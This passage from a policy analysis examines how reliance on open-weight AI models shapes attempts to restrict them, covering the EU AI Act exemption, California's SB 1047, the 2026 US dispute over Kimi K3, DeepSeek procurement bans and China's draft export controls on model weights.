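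These programmes could change their base model. The local-language texts that Chile and Singapore have gathered would be just as useful for training a different one, and several projects already use more than one base. Governments can also train a model from scratch, as Switzerland did with Apertus. At least 17 projects in the index do this, so depending on a foreign base is partly a choice to save money. A closed model would be a poor substitute, because most of these governments want a model they can publish themselves. consensusdrift reports that 43 of the 50 language-model projects in the index have released their weights or plan to. A ban on publishing weights would affect these governments as developers as well as users.

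The United States has a different kind of stake, which is mostly a hope that open models will bring it future influence and better suppliers. The ATOM Project welcomed the support for open-weight models in Trump's AI Action Plan, but also asked for several American laboratories with at least 10,000 advanced chips each. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says the US government sees geostrategic value in advanced open models. The armed forces may also become important users. In 2024, CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* found preliminary reasons to think that a varied supply of open models would benefit the Defense Department. There is little public evidence that American agencies would struggle without open models today.

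A government that depends on open models would bear part of the harm from restricting them. A health ministry whose hospitals run an open model can object in a cabinet meeting before any bill exists, without having to lobby as companies do. Officials who chose the model would also have to explain why they had built a public service on something the government now considers dangerous. A government can exempt its own agencies from a rule on private use, so that creates less conflict than a rule on publication, under which agencies that rely on a commercial developer's free releases would lose them along with everyone else.

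However, the states that depend most on other countries' models usually have little power over their release. Chile could forbid the publication of Latam-GPT, but it could not stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model. The American or Chinese government would make the most important decision, with little influence from Chile. Such dependence could still indirectly discourage the American government from restricting releases, since it wants allies to use American models and would expect them to turn to Chinese ones instead.

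### Who loses if the next release stays private

Users keep the weights they already have, so a ban on publishing new models would hurt them only if they need the next release. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, even China's draft export controls would reportedly exempt published weights. If users change models so often, no particular release is essential. On this view, the dependence argument is mistaken because users' attachment to existing models doesn't mean they need future ones.

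Some of the evidence supports this objection. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reported that traffic to Kimi models more than quadrupled in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out. Nearly all the extra traffic went to K3, which made up 82 per cent of the family's tokens by the last week of the month. But traffic to older Kimi models fell only slightly. People who had built something on an older model mostly kept using that model, at least for the first few weeks, and K3's popularity came from new work.

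Frequent switching is weaker support, because it can point either way. Someone who replaces a model every three months can switch easily, and could presumably leave open models fairly easily too. But they also value new releases and would notice immediately if those stopped. Whether they would fight a ban depends on how good the closed alternative is.

Users need upgrades for several reasons, most commonly competition. A company that sells a coding tool, as Anysphere does, has to keep up with rivals that use the latest closed models, and it could lose many of its customers if it relied on a year-old base model. Models also become outdated because they lack information about events after their training, and because makers of software and chips eventually stop supporting old designs. Security teams need to keep pace with attackers, as Hugging Face's investigation suggested. An old model may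 also lack the abilities safety researchers most want to study.

Fine-tuning can't fully make up for what a model's developer doesn't release, as Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Project Greenhouse*. They work at the University of Waterloo on rerankers, models that put the most relevant search results first and are usually fine-tuned from an open-weight model that somebody else trained. They represent the making of a model as a chain of datasets, weights and computations, and call the result "fully open and sovereign" only if every earlier link is public. A reranker built on weights whose training data and method are secret fails this test.

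Someone who has only the finished weights can keep adjusting them, but cannot go back to correct the training data and train a better base model. If the developer stops publishing new models, anyone who needs a better base has to find another or start again. This problem has become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up more than 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025.

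For a narrow task, training a new model from scratch may be affordable. Lin and colleagues trained a competitive reranker this way with public data, and ran most of their experiments on no more than a handful of graphics processors. They left out coding and general reasoning because they thought it unrealistic to compete with leading laboratories in every area. If open releases stop, a company that needs a good search tool could therefore train its own, but one that needs a general model near the frontier would have to find hundreds of millions of dollars or use a closed service.

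A restriction with a capability threshold would hurt users who need models above it, and spending gives a rough idea of how many there are. On Vercel's service, open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July 2026, to 8.6 per cent. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, accounted for over 90 per cent of the growth. Vercel contrasts these two models with cheap open models, whose usage had grown for months without an increase in revenue. Demand for the most capable open models was therefore still a small part of the market, but it was growing fast.

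But most of those customers use the models through a hosted service, so they could switch to a closed model if they accepted the price. Users who strongly need new releases often have a closed substitute, and users without one can often manage with old weights. The table sorts some typical cases by whether users need new releases and whether they have a closed substitute.

| | A closed service would do | A closed service would not do |
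|---|---|---|
| Existing weights are enough | A customer-service assistant on a hosted model | Medical note-taking on a hospital's own machines |
| Needs newer and more capable models | A coding tool that competes with closed rivals | Investigating attacks with confidential records, and safety research on the inner workings of advanced models |

A ban on publishing dangerous models would do the most harm to the users in the bottom right-hand cell. They are probably few, and a government could give some of them, such as vetted researchers, controlled access to a closed model's weights. Companies like the coding-tool maker are more numerous and have more money at stake, but they would mainly pay higher prices and depend more on their suppliers. That may be enough to make them oppose a ban, but it gives a government much less reason to reject one.

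## Attempts to restrict open models in the United States and Europe

If reliance makes open-weight models harder to restrict, attempts made before many people relied on them should have met less resistance. The European Union and California provide early cases from 2023 and 2024. Opponents won concessions in both places, though most of these opponents were developers, hosts and investors, not users. Users took a larger part in the American dispute over Kimi K3 in July and August 2026, after adoption had grown a great deal.

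### The exemption in the EU AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act that placed duties on the makers of "foundation models", general models that other products build on. This version exempted most open-source AI components but not foundation models, so a developer that published a model's weights would have had much the same duties as one that sold access.

Hugging Face, the code-hosting site GitHub and the research groups EleutherAI and LAION asked for lighter rules for open-source developers. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a national interest because the Paris start-up Mistral had published its first model in September and was campaigning against the rules. More than 150 executives, including some from large companies that might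 use AI, such as Siemens, Airbus and Renault, had also signed a letter of objection in June. They complained that the rules would harm Europe's competitiveness, but did not cite reliance on open models.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, excuses developers of open models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

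The opponents therefore won an exemption for less capable models but not for the most capable ones. The result resembles the "safe now, dangerous later" position, except that the EU set its threshold in law in advance and based it on computing power, a rough measure of danger. The Act does not ban anyone from publishing weights.

Mistral's behaviour suggests that its opposition had little to do with reliance on open weights. In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, the company released its most capable model as a closed service and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

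### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill introduced by California state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, would have applied to models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take precautions against catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's machines, so critics considered the bill a threat to open release.

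Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Hugging Face and several well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 100 start-ups, some of which presumably used open models. But the largest open-weight model of that summer, Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore not have taken away any existing model, and its critics were defending later releases.

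Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a model would become responsible for the result in place of the original developer. He also dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, which did not mention open models, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people used them.

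Opponents can evidently weaken or stop a rule before many businesses depend on open models. These cases suggest that *s*, the chance that an early attempt succeeds in the two-period example, may be fairly low in California and somewhat higher in the EU. Opposition in 2026 therefore isn't, by itself, evidence that reliance had grown.

### Kimi K3, from release to open letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Chinese news report *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (Guancha, 2026) said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters and repeated Moonshot's claim that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall.

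On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials might try to ban Chinese open models, and that some had tried something similar in 2025. That year the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively bar American access without a licence. It had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Two security agencies had considered issuing an official warning against using the models.

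Officials who thought regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four ideas. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and supporters of curbs had become more vocal. An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated such a ban.

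That same week, the administration found a different reason to act against Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that stole technology this way. But Kratsios also defended open models and ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) pointed out that this distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

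Nvidia and Microsoft led the response with the open letter of 24 July, which defended open weights on grounds of access, competition, control and security. It came eight days after K3's launch and four days after the Axios report. The signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot, according to Shepard (2026) in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. However, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*.

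OpenAI and Google signed the letter the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described both companies as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The New York Times reported that the two were also lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI could do both without contradicting the letter, which defended open weights in general but did not oppose restrictions on Chinese models.

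Huang also lobbied in person. He was scheduled to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who had called for mandatory safety tests, on 28 July. That same week, Huang met Trump, Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

### Who signed the letter

The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July and more than 270 by 3 August. The table sorts the first 25 by their main business and adds examples from the longer list.

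| Main interest | First 25 signatories | Examples of later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying chips, computers, cloud services or models | 10: Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Dell, Hugging Face, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, Reflection | Amazon, AMD, CoreWeave, Google, Intel, OpenAI |
| Investing | 3: Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst, 1789 Capital |
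| Using models in products or operations | 8: Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | DoorDash, Siemens, Spotify, Uber, Zendesk |
| Associations, non-profits and others | 4: American Innovators Network, Arena, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, the Open Compute Project Foundation |

The sorting is rough because a company such as Microsoft sells cloud services, develops models and uses them in its own products. But suppliers were the largest group among the 25 names on Nvidia's copy of the letter, and two of them led the campaign, as Olson's theory would predict. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta and Hugging Face had all opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, so part of the coalition predates most current use of open models.

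Users joined in larger numbers later. The longer list that Microsoft published includes delivery, music and payments companies, and many small firms that sell coding tools or customer-service software. DoorDash is the clearest case of a signatory that used Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak, it told House investigators that it had approved and deployed several families of them. The investigators also examined Airbnb and Anysphere, neither of which appears on the list under its own name.

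The list contains no hospital, university or high-street bank, although these include some of the users least able to accept a closed service. Their absence may mean little, because large institutions rarely approve a public statement within ten days and technology executives circulated the letter mainly among themselves. Still, the campaign gives little information about the users with the strongest reasons to depend on open models.

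Some researchers objected separately. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

### An "existential threat to hundreds of companies"

The strongest claim that companies depend on open models came from Harry Godfrey, executive director of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups. He told Bloomberg Television that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models from China and elsewhere, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

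Godfrey was describing a ban on open models from every country, whereas officials were considering curbs on Chinese ones. If only Chinese models were banned, his members could switch to American or European open models, which are often weaker but run on the same machines. He apparently did not say how many companies were at risk.

His claim is plausible for some firms. Nagle and Yue's estimates imply that moving to closed models would have raised the bills of open-model users on OpenRouter by roughly 24 to 84 per cent in 2025. At those rates, a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million that spends $3 million on open models would pay another $0.7 million to $2.5 million a year, and the higher figure could ruin it if it was already losing money. A start-up with the same revenue that spends $100,000 on open models would pay at most another $84,000. Nobody seems to have published the spending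 and margin figures needed to tell whether hundreds of companies resemble the first start-up.

Even if Godfrey is right, the danger to these companies comes from a higher price. A government restricting a dangerous model could reduce the damage to them by leaving cheaper, less capable open models available.

### What the White House exempted

On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies about a framework for testing advanced models before release. Trump had called for it in an executive order in June. Developers would submit their models voluntarily, and the government would have 30 days to examine them. Open-weight models would be exempt, but reports differed on which ones and for how long.

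- Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models, and that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.
- Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal article, described an exemption for open models made by American companies.
- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, said that officials had told American companies their Chinese rivals' open models would not face the tests.
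- The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, a Reuters report, made no distinction by country.
- Mitchell reported that officials were considering whether to add open models later. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American media, likewise said that open models might face review if their capabilities jumped.

The first four accounts are compatible. If the framework covers only closed models, it excludes both American and Chinese open models, and the Journal and Bloomberg each reported part of that result. The disagreement about how long the exemption lasts is harder to resolve because the White House refused to publish the framework. A temporary exemption would fit the "safe now, dangerous later" position quite well, provided that someone was measuring capabilities to detect a jump.

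An exemption from voluntary tests is also separate from the curbs that officials considered in July. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He said the government was separately negotiating restrictions on the use of Chinese models. So the decision of 4 August does not show that supporters of open weights defeated a ban.

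Exempting open models may matter more when they are American, because the government could ask their developers to fix or withhold a dangerous model before publication. The framework gives the government early access to closed models, which their developers could still withdraw later, but no agreed access to open ones. A voluntary test would have placed almost no burden on businesses that use open models, so their reliance on these models is an unconvincing explanation for the exemption.

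Five Democratic senators wrote to Trump the same day, asking for a law to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. They feared that unpredictable restrictions on American systems would make Chinese ones more attractive. Their concern, the reverse of the start-ups', was that stricter rules for American developers might increase reliance on the models Congress has the least control over.

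### How far reliance explains the outcome

The administration changed its approach after the letter. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the change followed an outcry from Silicon Valley and that the administration then focused on making American models more competitive. This is the best evidence that opponents influenced the decision, but it is weaker evidence that users' dependence did, because several other factors also favored the change.

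The administration already disliked regulation. It had rejected four similar measures in 2025, before K3 existed and when businesses used open models much less. If officials refused curbs both when use was low and when it was high, the second refusal is weak evidence about the effect of use. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that reliance had a strong influence or almost none. If the chance of seeing no broad ban was 90 per cent with a strong influence and 80 per cent with almost none, then seeing no ban should raise their belief in a strong influence from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent.

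However, between the two refusals Krishnan had left and officials concerned with national security had gained influence, so a refusal was perhaps less likely in 2026 than in 2025. That would make the 2026 refusal somewhat better evidence that the industry's campaign mattered.

The administration's general dislike of regulation also had limits. In June it had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models were offline for nearly three weeks, even though American businesses used them. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, still said in August that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Officials seem to have objected more to standing rules than to sudden action against a particular company. They could act suddenly against a closed model by sending its developer an order, but they had no comparable power over Moonshot.

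Chipmakers had their own reasons to oppose curbs. Shepard observed that wider use of open-weight models could increase Nvidia's sales, even if customers don't depend on the models. Nvidia would still have few such sales to defend if nobody ran open models. One could therefore argue that ordinary use enriches a few suppliers, who then fight restrictions. This version of the dependence argument is easier to support with the events of July 2026, but it doesn't require step 3, in which ending the reliance becomes costly.

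Rivalry with China complicates the case further because it made officials want both to act against Moonshot and to have strong American open models. It also gave them a reason for restraint. According to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, Beijing warned on 27 July that it would retaliate against any penalties on Chinese AI companies. Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping less than two months after the framework meeting.

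The most important limitation is that officials were concerned about where K3 came from and how Moonshot had made it, not that it was too dangerous to publish. On 23 July, the day before the letter, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's cyber abilities were well below those of leading closed models. Nobody had to choose between preserving American start-ups' savings and protecting the public from a serious risk. For instance, CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks, supported open weights in July, but that doesn't show it would defend the release of a model that could break into its customers' networks.

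The dispute supports step 4 of the dependence argument, that people with a stake in open models will organise, and shows that they can do so in about a week. It leaves step 5 largely untested. It also gives some support to the weaker version of the argument, that reliance narrows restrictions without preventing them, because the measures that followed were narrow. However, the administration had begun the main measure before the letter appeared.

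### Limits on government purchasing

While companies were campaigning against broad curbs, the administration had already prohibited DeepSeek's products in civilian agencies, but it did not publish the Department of Homeland Security's order until 20 October. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, dates the order to 24 July, the same day as the open letter. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the homeland security secretary's accompanying letter to 26 June. On either date, the decision came before most of the coalition's members had joined.

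The order requires agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models. Contractors must check whether they have supplied or used such products in their work for civilian agencies, and report any they find within three business days. An agency that can't perform an essential task without DeepSeek may ask for an exception, but must apply 60 days in advance.

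Orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence also exclude DeepSeek, but their definitions are narrower than the one for civilian agencies, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

No campaign comparable to the July letter appears to have followed, partly because the civilian order was secret for about three months and businesses could not have opposed it in time. The order also did not apply to the private market, and other suppliers were available. A government can evidently end its own use of a popular open model when few people inside it depend on that model. The number of agencies that applied for exceptions would be a rough measure of dependence if the government published it.

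Two proposals in Congress would go further. On 1 October Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Nick LaLota, a Republican, introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese AI models or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department and names ten companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that neither proposal was law by mid-October and that the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

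The defence provision also covers models substantially derived from a banned one through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. This prevents a supplier from renaming a Qwen model and selling it to the army. It also shifts the burden from agencies to American software companies, which may have built several products on a Chinese base model. A company that would have to repeat months of work to replace that model has a strong reason to oppose the provision, as expected from step 4.

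But the same provision could reduce reliance. A company that sells to both the government and private customers must either maintain two versions of its product or drop the Chinese model everywhere. In a hypothetical case, a second version costs $500,000 a year, while moving all customers to an American model costs $300,000 once plus $150,000 a year. Moving everyone would save the company money even in the first year. Zhou expects such a chilling effect among contractors and regulated businesses. A purchasing rule that passes while few suppliers depend on Chinese models could therefore make a later rule on commercial use easier to pass.

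### Support for American open models

Other measures would increase reliance on open weights, as long as the models are American. According to *GT Voice*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress advanced on 1 September, would encourage the use of approved open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The commentary criticized the bill as a double standard. The bill's sponsor, Representative Gabe Evans, presented it as a response to the security risks of foreign models.

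The bill would be a clearer case of policy feedback than the current practice of leaving open models alone. If the government encourages hospitals and manufacturers to adopt American open models, those users can later point out that they did what Congress asked. If Congress then wanted to stop the next release, it would face their objections and have to reverse its own earlier advice.

Investment could give open models more defenders. Reflection, an American developer, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in October. Zhou reported that Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection and that the two companies were discussing a closer relationship. Both had signed the July letter. If Beam's successors attract customers, Reflection and its largest backers will have a more direct interest in open release than they had during the dispute over K3.

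*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative research organisation, suggests that leading laboratories should receive protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The schedule would make it safer for businesses to plan around the next release, but it would also deepen their reliance on these models. The evaluation would have to remain strict even after customers had begun to expect a model on a particular date.

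The House report of 20 November made the same distinction, calling for bans on Chinese models and for stronger American models. Its proposals would also prevent organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on Chinese models.

By early December the companies that opposed curbs were in an uncertain position in Congress. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November during a scandal that raised concerns about Chinese intelligence, then returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. According to Lau and colleagues, the affair strengthened a bipartisan effort to add limits on chip exports to the defence bill. If Nvidia's influence had been the main obstacle to restricting open weights, its difficulties might have revived that idea too. But a few weeks is too short to tell, and chip sales were a more obvious target for lawmakers.

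Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was revising a bill on frontier AI to expand reporting of safety incidents. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. With that authority, officials could act against a closed model at any time, but they would have to stop an open-weight model before its developer published the weights.

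## China's draft export controls and developers that stopped releasing weights

American officials had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, but the Chinese government could have. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that would cover the weights of the largest Chinese models. A month later Alibaba launched a new flagship model without releasing its weights, as Meta had done in the spring. These cases are the main counterexample to the dependence argument, because they suggest that the supply of new open-weight models can shrink even while many people rely on it. The Chinese rules are weaker evidence than the companies' decisions, since they are still a draft and no developer is publicly known to have lost permission to publish.

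### What Announcement 48 would control

China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48 on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to a national catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), 23 of the additions concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Of the AI technologies, they would ban the export of six and require licences for 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

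The prohibitions cover AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models that developers trained on what China classifies as "core data". For other large models, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
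- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, checked which models met these conditions. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's estimates, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. But four models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no models that large, though their next ones might be.

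The parameter count covers models that the computing threshold misses because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, about 95 billion of them are active at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Alibaba would have to train this model on about 175 trillion tokens (10^26 / (6 × 95 × 10^9)) to reach the threshold. If all the parameters were active, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough.

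A developer could stay under the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but the top-ten condition might still apply. The draft does not name a ranking body, and the ranking can concern overall performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model. A popular but fairly weak model might therefore need a licence. None of the three conditions measures danger directly, and ChinaTalk considers this part of the draft mainly a way to protect intellectual property.

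One requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that registering is not the same as getting a licence. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a similar interim requirement and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license.

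### When publishing weights counts as an export

The commerce ministry explained its approach in answers that the Chinese news site IT Home (IT之家) reprinted in full in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The main question is whether controlled technology moves from China to another country. The table shows how this applies to a model that meets one of the three conditions.

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
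|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model through a paid interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a "lightweight" version on customers' devices | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Delivers the weights to a foreign customer | An export that needs a licence |
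| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export that may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Leaves already published weights online | Outside the controls |

The ministry said that developers releasing open-source technology could proceed almost as soon as they filed. But another law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), warns that the exemption for public technology does not cover a first release. A successor to Kimi K3 would therefore have to go through the automatic route, and the ministry has not yet said who qualifies for it or how to apply. It is also unclear whether "open source" would include weights under a restrictive licence, such as the one Moonshot uses for K3.

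A model trained on core data would not qualify for an automatic licence. A model of any size trained on less sensitive "important data" might also need a licence, with some exceptions. One exception covers models whose training material was no more than 0.1 per cent important data, if the developer also meets several safety conditions.

The draft would make it easier for a Chinese company to sell access to a large model than to publish or deliver its weights. Greenberg Traurig suggests that foreign companies may therefore find a hosted service simpler to arrange. A hosted service would not help a hospital that chose open weights to keep its records on its own machines. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought compliance might slow or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud providers, as Shivam reported. Once the weights were public, however,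 a foreign cloud provider could presumably download them like anyone else.

Public consultation ended on 15 November. On 20 November, Akin considered the scope of the controls unsettled, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated them as a proposal. The ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December, so only the registration duty was in force.

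That duty has not stopped open release. A week after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. As a state outlet, it has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, and it did not report whether other companies had faced delays.

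### How Chinese developers responded

In the weeks after the announcement, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones, according to Ding and Anderson. One reason may be that the draft would ban the export of some malicious-code technology outright, with no automatic route for open source. A developer that removed such abilities would have less reason to fear officials applying the ban to its model.

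But the draft was probably not the only reason. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Attacks using Chinese models had also become an embarrassment by November, after CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that a developer can reduce a model's offensive cyber abilities and still publish its weights. Users who want the model for writing software or summarising documents lose little. Security teams may lose more, because a model that is bad at finding ways to attack a system may also be less useful for testing that system's defences.

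Alibaba went further with Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. It did not publish the weights but promised smaller versions of the model soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so under the draft Alibaba would need a licence to export the weights.

There are reasons to doubt that the draft led Alibaba to withhold its model's weights, despite the timing. Alibaba could have registered and published, as DeepSeek reportedly did. ChinaTalk also observed that the exemption for public technology gives developers an incentive to release their largest models before the rules become final. If Alibaba was worried mainly about future licensing, publishing in November would have been safer. It may instead have wanted to charge for its best model.

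The closure may also be temporary. In *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, Stan (2026) contrasts the model with earlier Qwen flagships, whose weights were open. But Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.8-Max closed at first, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software research firm RedMonk. Alibaba later released the weights of a small version under a standard open-source licence, and those of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under terms that limit commercial use.

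### Companies that changed course without a law

Developers in the United States had for years released the weights of some models and withheld others without government instruction. OpenAI withheld its full GPT-2 model in 2019 and published it nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, then returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed in 2026, calling it "not suitable for open sourcing". It later promised to open Spark and announced a smaller open-weight version called Muse Glimmer. RedMonk noted that Meta then announced a newer version of Glimmer before publishing the weights of the first.

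Of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks, 51 per cent are open in some form. RedMonk could not identify a clear trend towards or away from openness, but it explains developers' changes of policy mostly in commercial terms. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of a model that cost billions, "I wouldn't give it away." Open release makes more sense for a company that earns money from something else, such as Nvidia with its chips or IBM with its consulting. A company can stop releasing weights when its model becomes good enough to sell, or start when it falls behind and needs users. Developers also worry that competitors will use open weights to train rival models through distillation.

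Developers can also become less open without closing a model completely. Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to K3 than to K2, and other developers wait longer before publishing weights. RedMonk found that Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more. A long delay matters mainly to users who need the newest models.

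### What users did next

Users who already had Llama or Qwen weights could keep them, and many probably did. No good count exists, but traffic to older Kimi models barely fell after K3 came out, so people often keep using a product that works. Chile's Latam-GPT still runs on Llama whatever Meta does with Muse Spark, although its developers will need a different base model if they want a much better version.

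Other users switched supplier. Most new work had moved away from Llama, much of it to Qwen, well before Meta closed its models. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter grew from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the summer of 2026. Fewer people therefore depended on Meta by the time it withdrew. Its departure shows that a once-popular supplier can leave without much disruption, but not what would happen if every supplier left at once.

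A third possibility is that users paid for the closed version, but there seem to be no figures on how many did. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, so a firm that sends it 10 billion input tokens a month would pay $15,000, plus output charges. At the average 2025 price of open models, the whole bill would be $2,300. Some Qwen users would pay the higher price because their staff know how the models behave, while others could move to Kimi K3.1 Pro and keep control of the weights.

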